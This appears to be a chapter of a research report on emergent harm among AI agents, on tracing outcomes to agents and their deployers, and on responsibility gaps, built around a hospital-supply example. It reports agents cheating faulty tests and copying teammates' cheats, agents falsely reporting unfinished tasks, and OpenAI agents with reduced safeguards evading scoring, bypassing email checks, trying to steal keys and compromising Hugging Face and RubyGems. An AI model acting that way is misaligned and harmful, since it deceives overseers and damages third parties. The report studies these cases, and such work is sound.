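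Keppo and colleagues think the price matters, rather than its cause, because buyers pay it in either case. They are right about the harm, but the cause determines who can fix it. A vendor can correct an agent that misreads currencies, whereas an agent that copies its rival's price may look competitive until its rival is an identical agent.

There is little evidence from real markets. Keppo and colleagues say that firms have used language models for pricing too recently to generate public data at scale. They cite a field study by Assad and others, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them, as one would expect if the increase came from interaction between the algorithms.

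### Cheating that spreads

One agent's misconduct can spread to a whole team even if the same agents rarely misbehave alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the test, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer needed to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

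When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of each member's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Even in the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, whose wording the deployer controls, rather than to being in a team. The sentence stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who did not receive it.

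Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer let through only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated. A warning in the team chat worked better, especially if it arrived before the system had accepted a cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, when shown an accepted cheat, reported the faulty test in all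 84 cases.

Most of this is a spreading fault in the sense used here, even though the paper's title includes the word "emergence". Every agent that cheated broke an explicit rule, and an investigator could look for the one that cheated first. The deployer could also have fixed many things, starting with the faulty test. The results are more troubling for a vendor that tests one agent at a time, because it would see the 7% but never the 94%.

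### Agents with separate owners

Studies of agents with different owners are messier. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks on two chat servers. Each agent had an owner, a virtual machine and unrestricted use of its tools. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to break them.

The eleven case studies by Shapira and colleagues are mostly about single agents. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information, and reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Some unsafe practices and libellous claims did pass between agents, but people initiated most of the agents' actions, and all the agents ran in one laboratory. The researchers wanted to discover what could go wrong, which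 a single example can show, so their study has no comparison group and cannot be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. It seemed to have a huge population of agents with many owners, which the laboratories lacked. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion based on crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents and describes the forum as having no human users in the loop.

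In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) analysed 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the first two weeks and found a great deal of human influence. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at fixed intervals. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person can prompt it at any time. Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. For example, gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a value of about 0.2.

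Li treats agents that score below 0.5 as autonomous and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% scored above 1, and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral episodes he traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, posting in close coordination, had written 32% of all comments. Their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

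Li's percentages are rough. Shapira and colleagues, who used OpenClaw at about the same time, found that its scheduled tasks often failed to run, which would make an autonomous agent look erratic. Li's best check comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to log their agent in again. The irregular agents came back first. This fits his theory, but it could also mean that their owners were more attentive.

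The timing test can also err in the other direction, because an agent that posts at regular intervals may still be following a person's script. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that define an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. It also describes people running high-volume spam campaigns and planting hidden instructions for other agents to read. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that changes to hard limits in the platform's instructions altered behaviour overnight. It also found that agents hardly ever argued or returned one another's attention, which leaves little interaction from which group behaviour could emerge.

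*The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites studies of coordinated swarms of agents that extracted access keys. If the studies are right, real harm occurred among agents with many owners. But on a platform with so much covert human direction, coordination alone does not show that the outcome was emergent.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The clearest case of real harm from agents acting together involved agents run by a single company. In 2026, OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards to test how well they could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but according to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in activity against Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and compromised parts of its systems.

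Shivam's account draws on reports by OpenAI and by METR, an AI safety research organisation. Many of the agents had treated their assigned tasks as impossible and were looking for ways around the automatic scoring. The agents did not set out to attack Hugging Face. They shared tools and discoveries, split problems into parts and gave one another assignments. One agent issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often delegated further. METR examined 30 agents' records in detail and found that nine had received work that originated with this agent.

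The tendency to cheat on a test was a fault of individual agents, but the division of labour was emergent, because no principal had asked for it and an agent working alone could not have produced it. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how far the same agents would have got in isolation.

OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals should have prompted it to respond sooner. Shivam reports that agents had already left notes for one another during training runs in May. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, in The Straits Times, reports that on 13 May OpenAI's agents also took over two Hugging Face user accounts and appeared to probe Hugging Face's network. Outsiders were the first to report several of the incidents, including one that affected RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

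Once people understood what had happened, OpenAI was obviously the responsible organisation. It had the agents' messages, could change how it ran them, and could explain its conduct to the public and to Hugging Face. If the 700 agents had instead belonged to 700 customers who had each given an ordinary instruction, the damage could have been the same, but no company would have held all the messages or been able to stop all the agents.

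### Emergent harm with many deployers

Sorted by the nature of the outcome and the number of deployers, the cases fall as follows.

| Case | Emergent or spreading fault? | Deployers | Real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | Emergent | One research team | None |
| Number-guessing groups | Emergent | One researcher | None |
| Pricing agents that respond to rivals | Emergent | One research team, simulating two to five firms | None |
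| Pricing agents that misread the market | Single-agent fault | One research team, simulating two firms | None |
| Copied cheats in programming | Mostly a spreading fault | One researcher | None |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Mostly single-agent faults, some of which spread | Several owners in one laboratory | Contained in the laboratory |
| Moltbook | Mostly directed by people, where researchers could tell | Many | Spam and attempted attacks |
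| Hugging Face breach | Emergent, built on single-agent faults | One | Yes |
| Pricing algorithms in real markets | Possibly emergent | Many | Probably, through higher margins |

None of the cases with language-model agents is clearly an emergent outcome that caused real harm and involved many deployers. The field study of pricing algorithms comes closest, but the higher margins it found are only indirect evidence of how the programs affected one another.

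This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because few organisations had deliberately connected their agents to those of others by mid-2026, so such harm had had little opportunity to occur. It would also be easy to miss, because each deployer would see only its own agent behaving normally. Reid and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how groups of agents fail. On the other hand, millions of agents met on Moltbook, and people turned out to have contributed heavily to the most dramatic behaviour there. Anyone who claims that emergent harm is already common in open networks still needs to provide examples.

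The laboratory pricing experiments show that, at least in simulated markets, good conduct by each deployer does not guarantee an acceptable joint result. Laboratory experiments can also isolate causes, because researchers can rerun the same month with one firm's agent replaced, which is rarely possible in a real market.

These experiments cannot show how likely harm is in real markets without evidence of how those markets compare with the simulated ones. The experimenters decide how many agents take part, which models they run and what they can see, and these choices can change the results. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, adding two sellers to a group of three cut the price increase from 36% to 3%. Simulated markets also tend to leave out managers who override a strange price and new firms that enter to undercut it.

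The pricing results may understate the risk to the hospital. High prices are hard to sustain because each seller has reason to undercut the others, so a little variety among the agents can bring prices down. Variety may not prevent over-ordering in a shortage, because patient and short-sighted agents both have reason to buy before stock runs out, and more reason if they expect others to do the same. Quite different agents from four vendors could therefore all raise their orders on the same morning. Researchers could test this cheaply by connecting purchasing agents from several vendors to one simulated feed. The experiment would not show how many real suppliers have customers whose agents watch the same feed.

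## Tracing an outcome to an agent and an agent to a deployer

If the hospital's managers suspected that purchasing agents had emptied the supplier's stock, they would need to find out which agents' orders left nothing for the hospital and who deployed those agents. The premise that every agent has a traceable deployer concerns only the second question, but a forum needs both answers before it can ask anyone to explain.

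Investigators can know who deployed a group of agents without knowing which agent caused an outcome, and vice versa. After the Hugging Face breach, the agents clearly belonged to OpenAI, but METR had to go through individual records to learn how one agent's assignments had spread. On Moltbook, anyone can see which account wrote a post, but not who runs the account.

### What a log must record

A list of the four firms' orders, with times and amounts, would show who bought what, but not why an agent ordered 30 units instead of 10. That depended on what the public feed displayed when the agent last read it, so an investigator would need several kinds of record.

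| Record | Question it answers | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What did the principal ask for? | The firm's rules on how much to order |
| What the agent read | What was it reacting to? | The state of the feed just before the order |
| Actions | What did it do? | An order for 30 units |
| Handovers | Who passed the task to whom, and in what words? | Whether the agent subcontracted the purchase |
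| Versions | Which model, software and tools was it using? | Whether the vendor had updated the agent that week |

In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that because blame depends on foresight, records should include what each company knew or should have known at the time, which ordinary software logs leave out. They also want companies to document before launch who supplies each model and tool, and which components depend on which. They call the whole record provenance.

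Even research data often omits what the agents read. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses the TraceElephant dataset, which includes the context each agent saw at every step, but the researchers discarded that context to make the data match an older benchmark, Who&When, which has only the agents' outputs.

### Finding the decisive error automatically

Reading a long log by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the error, a task they call failure attribution. Who&When, from 2025, was the first benchmark for this task in multi-agent systems. A program reads the log of a failed run and must name the agent responsible ("who") and the step at which it made the decisive error ("when"). *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes the benchmark as 184 failed runs by two agent systems, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

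In the definition used by Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, exactly one agent acts at each step. Let Δ(i) be 1 if correcting step i, and letting the run continue from there, would turn the failure into a success. Otherwise Δ(i) is 0. The program has to find

i* = min { i : Δ(i) = 1 }

which is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. For example, a planner writes down the wrong date at step 3, a second agent therefore opens the wrong document at step 7, and a third gives the wrong answer at step 12. Correcting any of these steps might have saved the run, so the decisive error is the planner's.

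Researchers report step accuracy, the share of runs in which the program finds the right step, and agent accuracy, the share in which it names the right agent. Agent accuracy is more lenient because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a program can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. It can also name the right agent by luck. *POIROT* (2026) uses 121 cases from Who&When, of which 23 have two agents, 89 have three and 9 have four, so random guessing would name the right agent in about 36% of them.

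Early methods used a language model to find the error. According to *BLADE* (2026), the model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly halved the log to narrow the search. Liao and colleagues instead reconstruct how the error spread. Their program finds the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied its information. It then works forwards, marking where errors entered, changed or disappeared, and separately looks for agents stuck in a loop. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges which correction would have prevented the failure.

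In October 2026 this method achieved the best step accuracy so far on both parts of Who&When, beating the previous best by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points. The first part has only 58 runs, so a gain of 3.45 points means two more correct answers.

Experts judged which error was decisive when they labelled the benchmark's runs, and Liao and colleagues use a model to predict how the corrected run would go, so neither the benchmark nor the method reruns anything. If several corrections would have worked, their program applies fixed rules, for instance to separate the author of a bad plan from the agent that carried it out. Those rules are reasonable, but they are partly decisions about responsibility, and a court or regulator might decide differently.

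A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, has more reliable labels. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators inserted a known error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs as nearly solved and tests on 1,750 runs with several agents. However, an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can give the answer away, so a program may score high without comparing the steps with one another.

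Automatic attribution will probably become useful to a company that runs all the agents, holds the whole log and is looking for a mistake. In an open network, several firms may each hold only part of the log and not want to share it. Their agents also act at the same time instead of taking turns. Finally, the method always searches for an error, and an emergent outcome may not involve one.

### Coordination through shared state

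Attribution is harder still when agents never address one another and only change something they share. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, Rodriguez (2026) had agents fill in a meeting-room schedule without a manager or messages between them. Software scored each part of the schedule for gaps and double bookings. Agents proposed changes to the parts with bad scores, and the software applied those that improved the scores.

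These agents solved 48.5% of the problems, compared with 11.1% for agents that discussed their proposals and 1.5% for agents under a manager. The comparison slightly favours the method, because the manager could make only one change per round, and all the agents ran on very small models. Still, it suggests companies may have good reasons to adopt a form of coordination that is hard to audit. Each assignment by a manager leaves a record, but Rodriguez acknowledges that under this method several agents can contribute to the same part of the schedule without any record of which one "owned" the outcome.

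The record is missing because shared state normally keeps only the latest value. A schedule shows where a meeting is now, but not which three agents moved it. Rodriguez would fix this by logging every proposed change along with its author, the score that prompted it and the result of the check.

That works when one organisation runs the schedule. But in the hospital example, the operator of the public feed would have to record each change to the signal and, ideally, who read which version, although operators of open feeds usually don't know who their readers are. Suppose firm A's agent orders 30 units at 9:00, the feed signals scarcity at 9:05 and firm B's agent orders 30 units at 9:10. B's agent may have reacted to the new signal, or it may have read the feed at 8:55 and been reacting to something else. The order times would be the same either way, so only a record of what B's agent read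 can distinguish the two cases.

### Proving whom an agent acts for

The second task is to connect an agent to a person or company. Reid and colleagues describe the main building blocks, which are decentralised identifiers, verifiable credentials and a binding to a principal. If a purchasing agent approached a supplier that had never dealt with it before, they would work roughly as follows:

1. The agent presents an identifier linked to a pair of cryptographic keys. It uses its private key to sign a random message from the supplier, and the supplier checks the signature with the matching public key. The supplier can now recognise the same key-holder next time, but still doesn't know who that is.
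2. The agent presents a credential, which is a statement about the identifier signed by an issuer that the supplier trusts. It might state that the agent may order goods for Firm A. The supplier checks the issuer's signature and whether the credential is still valid.
3. The supplier relies on the issuer to have verified Firm A, for instance in a company register, and to have recorded the agent under its name. This binding also lets others see when two agents have the same principal.
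4. The agent signs its orders, so that an investigator can later connect each log entry to the identifier and, through the credential, to Firm A.

All this establishes who vouches for an agent, not whether the agent behaves well. It also fails if someone steals the private key.

The credential must also name the right party. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that an agent usually has a chain of people behind it: the model's developer, the vendor, the business that gave the agent access, and the employee who started it, sometimes without telling IT. A credential that names only the business would be enough to apply a rule about deployers, but someone complaining about a defective product would need to know the vendor.

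Ordinary commerce already helps trace agents to their deployers. With Mastercard's agent payments, the merchant and the banks on both sides can recognise that an agent made the purchase, and the customer's bank has identified the cardholder. The hospital's supplier knows its four other customers because it sends them goods and invoices. Anonymity is a more serious problem when agents only read, post, upload or probe, because these actions don't require a delivery address.

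### What the protocols provide

Agents from different companies need common protocols to find one another and exchange messages, and these protocols would be a natural place for an audit trail. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares five protocols against six governance needs. A need counts as partly met if the protocol's specification covers some of it.

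| Protocol | Main purpose | Membership | Deliberation | Voting | Preserving dissent | Escalation to a human | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools and data | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| A2A | Finding agents and delegating tasks | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ACP | Structured messages and negotiation | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
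| ANP | Routing messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ERC-8004 | Identity and reputation on a blockchain | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |

No protocol in the table fully meets any of the six needs. These gaps matter less for attribution than the table suggests, because Kang and Diponegoro were asking whether agents could make collective decisions, such as whether a software design complies with the rules. Purchasing agents in a market have little reason to hold a vote. Identity was not one of the needs, but two of the protocols provide for it, ANP through decentralised identifiers and ERC-8004 through a public registry of agents.

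The most important need here is audit, which Kang and Diponegoro define as a log that reveals tampering and lets someone reconstruct a decision. MCP returns structured responses from tools but does not protect them from later changes. ERC-8004 protects its entries better because a blockchain is hard to alter, but they were not designed for reconstructing decisions. An optional A2A extension adds a common reference number that would let two companies match entries in their logs, though either could still edit its own.

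Companies can add their own record-keeping on top of the protocols, and Amazon's service for running agents already includes an audit log. But an investigator tracing a task through five companies can rely only on what all five record, and the protocols currently guarantee almost no records.

### Missing issuers, false identities and weak revocation

The larger difficulty in open environments is that nobody has to take part. Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which identity then fails.

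An agent may have no one to issue it a credential. A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents, but it has no incentive to do so for agents it does not control, and an agent that someone runs at home has no obvious place to get one. Many agents therefore have no identity that others can check, so an agent that cheats one counterparty can use a different name with the next.

Reid and colleagues compare this with encrypted web traffic, where the free, automated issuer Let's Encrypt helped make certificates near-universal. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is. A similar service for agents could quickly provide the identifier, but checking the principal behind it is slower and costs more.

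Another failure is the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. If reputation depends on other agents' reports, someone can register four agents and have three of them praise the fourth. Reid and colleagues propose binding every agent to a principal and allowing each person only one root credential, from which all of that person's agents would derive theirs.

Moltbook shows how easy it can be to create extra identities. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports finding an exposed database that listed 1.5 million registered agents but about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. A simple program could register accounts without limit, and the site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI system.

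The ratio does not mean that a typical owner ran 88 active agents. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of activity on the site, links the founder's X account to 2,328 agents but no other X account to more than four. Most of the mass-registered accounts probably never posted or never named an owner. The founder used the 2,328 agents for maintenance and testing, so having many accounts does not prove deceit.

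Without the database, outsiders have to infer common ownership from behaviour. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for identical posts, simultaneous activity, similar names and agents that replied to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 13.7% showed at least one of these signs. The largest group was 136 accounts that posted the same command to create a digital token 2,411 times. The command looks the same whoever sends it, so the accounts could belong to one operator or to 136 people who each wanted the token. Li, whose timing test separated human-directed agents from autonomous ones, argues that attribution on such sites is not inherently intractable. That may be right for determining how an agent is controlled, but the test does not identify who controls it.

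The remaining weakness is revocation. A firm needs to cancel an agent's credential if it shuts the agent down or finds that someone has stolen the agent's key. In a decentralised system, no central provider is in contact with everyone who might check the credential, so the firm cannot reliably warn them all. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead. A thief can use a one-day credential for at most a day, but renewing it daily is inconvenient for an agent that runs for months. Credential theft was a real danger at Moltbook, where the exposed database also held every agent's login tokens. Anyone who found them could have posted as any agent on the site, and even a completely accurate list of owners would then have identified the wrong person.

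### The RubyGems attack

In May 2026, agents flooded the software repository RubyGems with more than 2,000 packages in two days. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) reports that the agents got around the site's email confirmation to create many accounts. They also tried to steal users' access keys and ran their own code on a related documentation site. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 packages.

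Security companies noticed the campaign at once but could not explain it. The packages were collecting publicly available documents from British local councils. Kitts and colleagues did not publish their case that the agents were OpenAI's until 11 September, four months later.

They had no access to OpenAI's logs and worked from the public packages. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and one gave a contact address beginning with "openai". A detection program classified the code it was given as written entirely by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the agents had also accessed 49 of the same files as a swarm that had earlier taken over a German-language wiki.

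The names were the most eye-catching evidence but not the strongest, because anyone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have typed the same three letters. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the programmer Willison (2026) was most persuaded by the similarity to the wiki incident, because OpenAI had already confirmed that the agents in that incident were its own. OpenAI then confirmed this case too. The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* reports that OpenAI described the tasks as benign and that RubyGems could not determine whether AI agents had made the packages. RubyGems also found no evidence that the attempts to steal keys had succeeded.

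The case partly supports the premise, since there was a deployer and outsiders eventually found it. But the search was about as easy as such searches get, because a single company was behind the agents, the agents had practically labelled their packages, and an earlier incident provided a match. Without these advantages, the search might well have ended at a list of throwaway accounts.

OpenAI could have settled the question from its own records, but it reportedly never told RubyGems about the attack. Willison suggests that the company either could not find the attack in its logs or found it and did not disclose it. Better logs would fix only the first problem, while the second calls for a duty to disclose and someone to enforce it.

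Agent credentials would have shortened the search only if the agents had used them, and agents that evade an email check are unlikely to offer a verified identity. RubyGems could require a credential from every uploader, but this would exclude volunteers who have none or prefer to stay anonymous. A repository with such a rule would in effect move from the open tier to the federated one.

### Whether responsibility depends on records

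Hu and colleagues make the strongest claim for better records. They call explicit provenance the "necessary condition for responsible agentic AI". When a harm comes from a combination of components that each passed its own safety review, they argue, every company can point to another, and nobody can be held responsible without evidence of how much each contributed. They define the contribution of a party p as

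κ(p) = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, if p's decisions are removed)

If the probability of harm was 90% in the actual run and would have been 60% without party p's decisions, p's contribution is 0.3. A party's share of responsibility depends on its contribution and on whether it could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe κ directly, so investigators would have to estimate it, for example by replaying a run with one component switched off. As a first step, the researchers built monitors that read the beginning of a run and predict whether it will fail. These did much better than chance on four benchmarks. In one web-browsing example, a badly aimed search query was a warning sign. The monitor predicted only that the run would fail, and the researchers themselves attributed the query to a tool developer who had not set proper limits.

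The claim that all responsibility depends on such records is too strong, because neither vicarious liability nor role responsibility requires a causal contribution. Hu and colleagues themselves assign any share they cannot attribute to individual parties to the institutions that could have closed the gap. Responsibility in proportion to contribution does depend on records, and it is the kind deployers are most likely to accept as fair.

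Hu and colleagues consider the objection that detailed logging favours large companies and slows down useful products. They reply that the real obstacle for agents is lack of trust, and that provenance would build trust. This may be true of the industry as a whole, but it does not help a hobbyist or a small firm that has to pay for the logging. The market may not solve the problem either. Hu and colleagues observe that when everyone benefits from testing combinations of components but each company pays for its own tests, the rational choice is to do none. The same applies to keeping logs that mainly help other people's investigations.

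Keeping records to trace agents also creates privacy risks. A complete log of a purchasing agent contains the firm's stock levels, price limits and suppliers, and competitors that pooled such logs would learn information about each other that competition law is meant to stop them from sharing. A register of agents' owners is also sensitive. The Moltbook database that revealed the number of owners also exposed their email addresses, along with private messages, some of which contained access keys for other services.

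A reasonable compromise is for each firm to keep its own log and open it only to an authorised investigator, and for agents to use pseudonyms that an issuer can resolve if a court orders it. The issuer's list of identities would still be a target for theft, and this compromise doesn't settle who should run the service.

No such arrangement covers agents whose owners refuse to join. Deployers can partly protect themselves. Reid and colleagues suggest that deployers treat unknown counterparties as untrusted, limit what is at stake in each dealing and demand more verification as the stakes rise. This limits a firm's losses from an anonymous agent, but it does not help a third party such as the hospital, which never dealt with the agent.

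### The hospital example with perfect records

Suppose none of these obstacles existed. All four purchasing agents would carry valid credentials, each firm would have logged everything its agent read and did, the feed's operator would have recorded every change to the signal, and an investigator would have access to all these records. The investigator could name the four firms within an hour and rule out a hacked agent or a faulty update. That would be an improvement on what the hospital knows now, which is only that the supplier has run out.

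The records would also show how the shortage developed. The first firm's order for 30 units may have set off the scarcity signal and led the other agents to follow. In that case, if its agent had ordered 10 units as usual, the others would have done the same and the hospital would have received its 20. The investigator could identify the order from the log as the decisive step, but it was an ordinary purchase within the firm's instructions, so the investigator would not have found an error.

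Alternatively, something outside the group, such as a news report, may have triggered the signal, and all four agents reacted to it independently. If the investigator replaces any one order for 30 units with an order for 10, the firms still buy all 100 units and the hospital still gets nothing. Δ is 0 for every order, so the search finds no decisive error. Each firm's contribution is also zero by Hu and colleagues' measure, although the four orders together took the supplier's entire stock. The log names the four firms and is correct in every detail, but it does not show how to divide responsibility among them.

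## Dividing responsibility when no contribution is decisive

Even with perfect records, each firm could point out that the hospital would have gone without its 20 units no matter what that firm did. If that excuse is valid, the premise that a deployer can foresee and influence the outcome fails, and nobody may be responsible. Otherwise, someone still has to decide how much of the shortage each firm is responsible for.

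### The responsibility-gap argument

The best-known argument that nobody may be responsible for what a machine does dates from 2004, when Matthias published *The responsibility gap*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she has control over it, which means that she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual specifies how the machine will behave, so the operator answers for what it does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for defects.
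3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control to be responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since installation. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society has to deal with the responsibility gap.

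The weak point in Matthias's argument is its idea of control, because people can control some things about a machine without controlling others. Matthias himself explains that a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. The manufacturer of a lift that learns this way cannot predict any particular wait, but can predict that some waits will be long, and can program the lift never to leave anyone waiting for more than five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Much of what deployer-based rules require of a firm, such as setting limits, monitoring and warning, can also be done without predicting any particular event.

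The argument also fits the hospital example badly. Each firm could predict how its own agent would respond to the feed, but not what the other three agents would do. Four simple programs that never learned anything would have caused the same shortage, so the difficulty comes from the combination of agents and would remain even if each one were predictable on its own.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) draws a stronger conclusion from similar premises. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The more the decision was the machine's own, he argues, the less reasonable it is to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine responsible. But he also argues that a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin.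 He concludes that using such weapons at all would be unethical.

He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that would typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. If we applied that standard to purchasing agents, one freak shortage would not be enough to reject them, but a market that regularly deprived hospitals of supplies with nobody responsible would be much harder to defend.

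Two replies to Sparrow rely on how armies work. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, like signing a blank cheque. Both ideas could work inside a company, but an open network has no ranks, and nobody has the standing to accept responsibility on behalf of four competing firms. Each firm could accept responsibility for its own agent, but the hospital would then have four firms, each responsible for a purchase that made no difference on its own.

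### Many hands and shared agency

The problem of many hands is an older version of the difficulty that involves no machines. Bovens describes it in large organisations. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about it in 1980 with government officials in mind, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to software, which also usually has many authors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible when something goes wrong.

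Dividing responsibility can involve two problems. The first is not knowing who did what, which better records would solve. The second remains even when everyone's part is known, because no single part was enough to produce or prevent the result. With perfect records, the hospital has only the second problem.

People who act together share responsibility for what they do, but the four firms did not act together. They had no plan and did not even know about one another's agents. If they had agreed to buy up the stock, each would be responsible for the whole plan because it took part, even if the other three could have managed without it.

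Responsibility can still be shared among the people behind a single agent. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) examine how users, developers and agents might share it, and distinguish an agent designed to copy its user's attitude to risk from an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. Tripling an order at the first hint of scarcity reflects such an attitude, because the buyer would rather have too much than too little. If the agent learned this caution from the firm, the firm seems more responsible for it, and if the vendor built it in, the vendor does. But this only divides one agent's share of responsibility between a firm and its vendor, and someone must first establish how large that share is.

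### Responsibility voids

Game theorists have defined responsibility gaps precisely enough to test on examples. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count someone as responsible for a bad outcome only if that person could have prevented it whatever everyone else did. If nobody meets this condition, there is a gap, which other writers call a responsibility void. If several people meet it, responsibility is diffuse, and each can blame the others.

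Suppose that the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible. Now suppose that a prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both support a pardon. If neither supports it, neither could have saved the prisoner by acting alone, so there is a gap in responsibility.

The hospital's shortage is like the failed pardon. A firm that orders its usual 10 units cannot guarantee the hospital's supply, because the other three firms may each order 30 and take the remaining 90 units. By this standard, none of the four firms is responsible.

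Jiang and Naumov note that a common remedy is to have people act in turn, so that each can see what the others have already done. This would not help the hospital. By the fourth agent's turn, three large orders are already in. The third agent could order 10 units, but it could not stop the fourth from ordering 30. Even when taking turns closes a gap, it may leave several people responsible, who can then blame one another. Jiang and Naumov also prove that no efficient general procedure can check whether a way of making decisions is free of gaps.

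According to their summary, Braham and van Hees showed that in one type of group decision, the only way to rule out voids without making different people responsible for different aspects of the outcome is to let one person decide everything. Naumov and Tao later found a less demanding condition for decisions made over several rounds. If everyone has full information, there is no void as long as every possible course of events includes a point where someone, not necessarily the same person each time, can settle the matter alone. Unlike the purchasing firms, the supplier in the hospital example has this power, because it could reserve 20 units before selling to anyone else.

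Requiring a guarantee is arguably too strict. A night watchman who could very probably have stopped a burglary would escape all responsibility because the burglar might have found another way in. The standard also overlooks control that people have only in small groups. Although no single firm could have guaranteed the hospital's supply, any two of the four could have done so by ordering 10 units each. Even if the other two had ordered 30 each, the four firms would have bought only 80 units.

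### Four orders that arrive together

Suppose a news report causes the feed to indicate scarcity, all four agents react independently, and their four orders for 30 units reach the supplier together. There are several ways to decide whether a firm caused the shortage, and some also measure how much it contributed.

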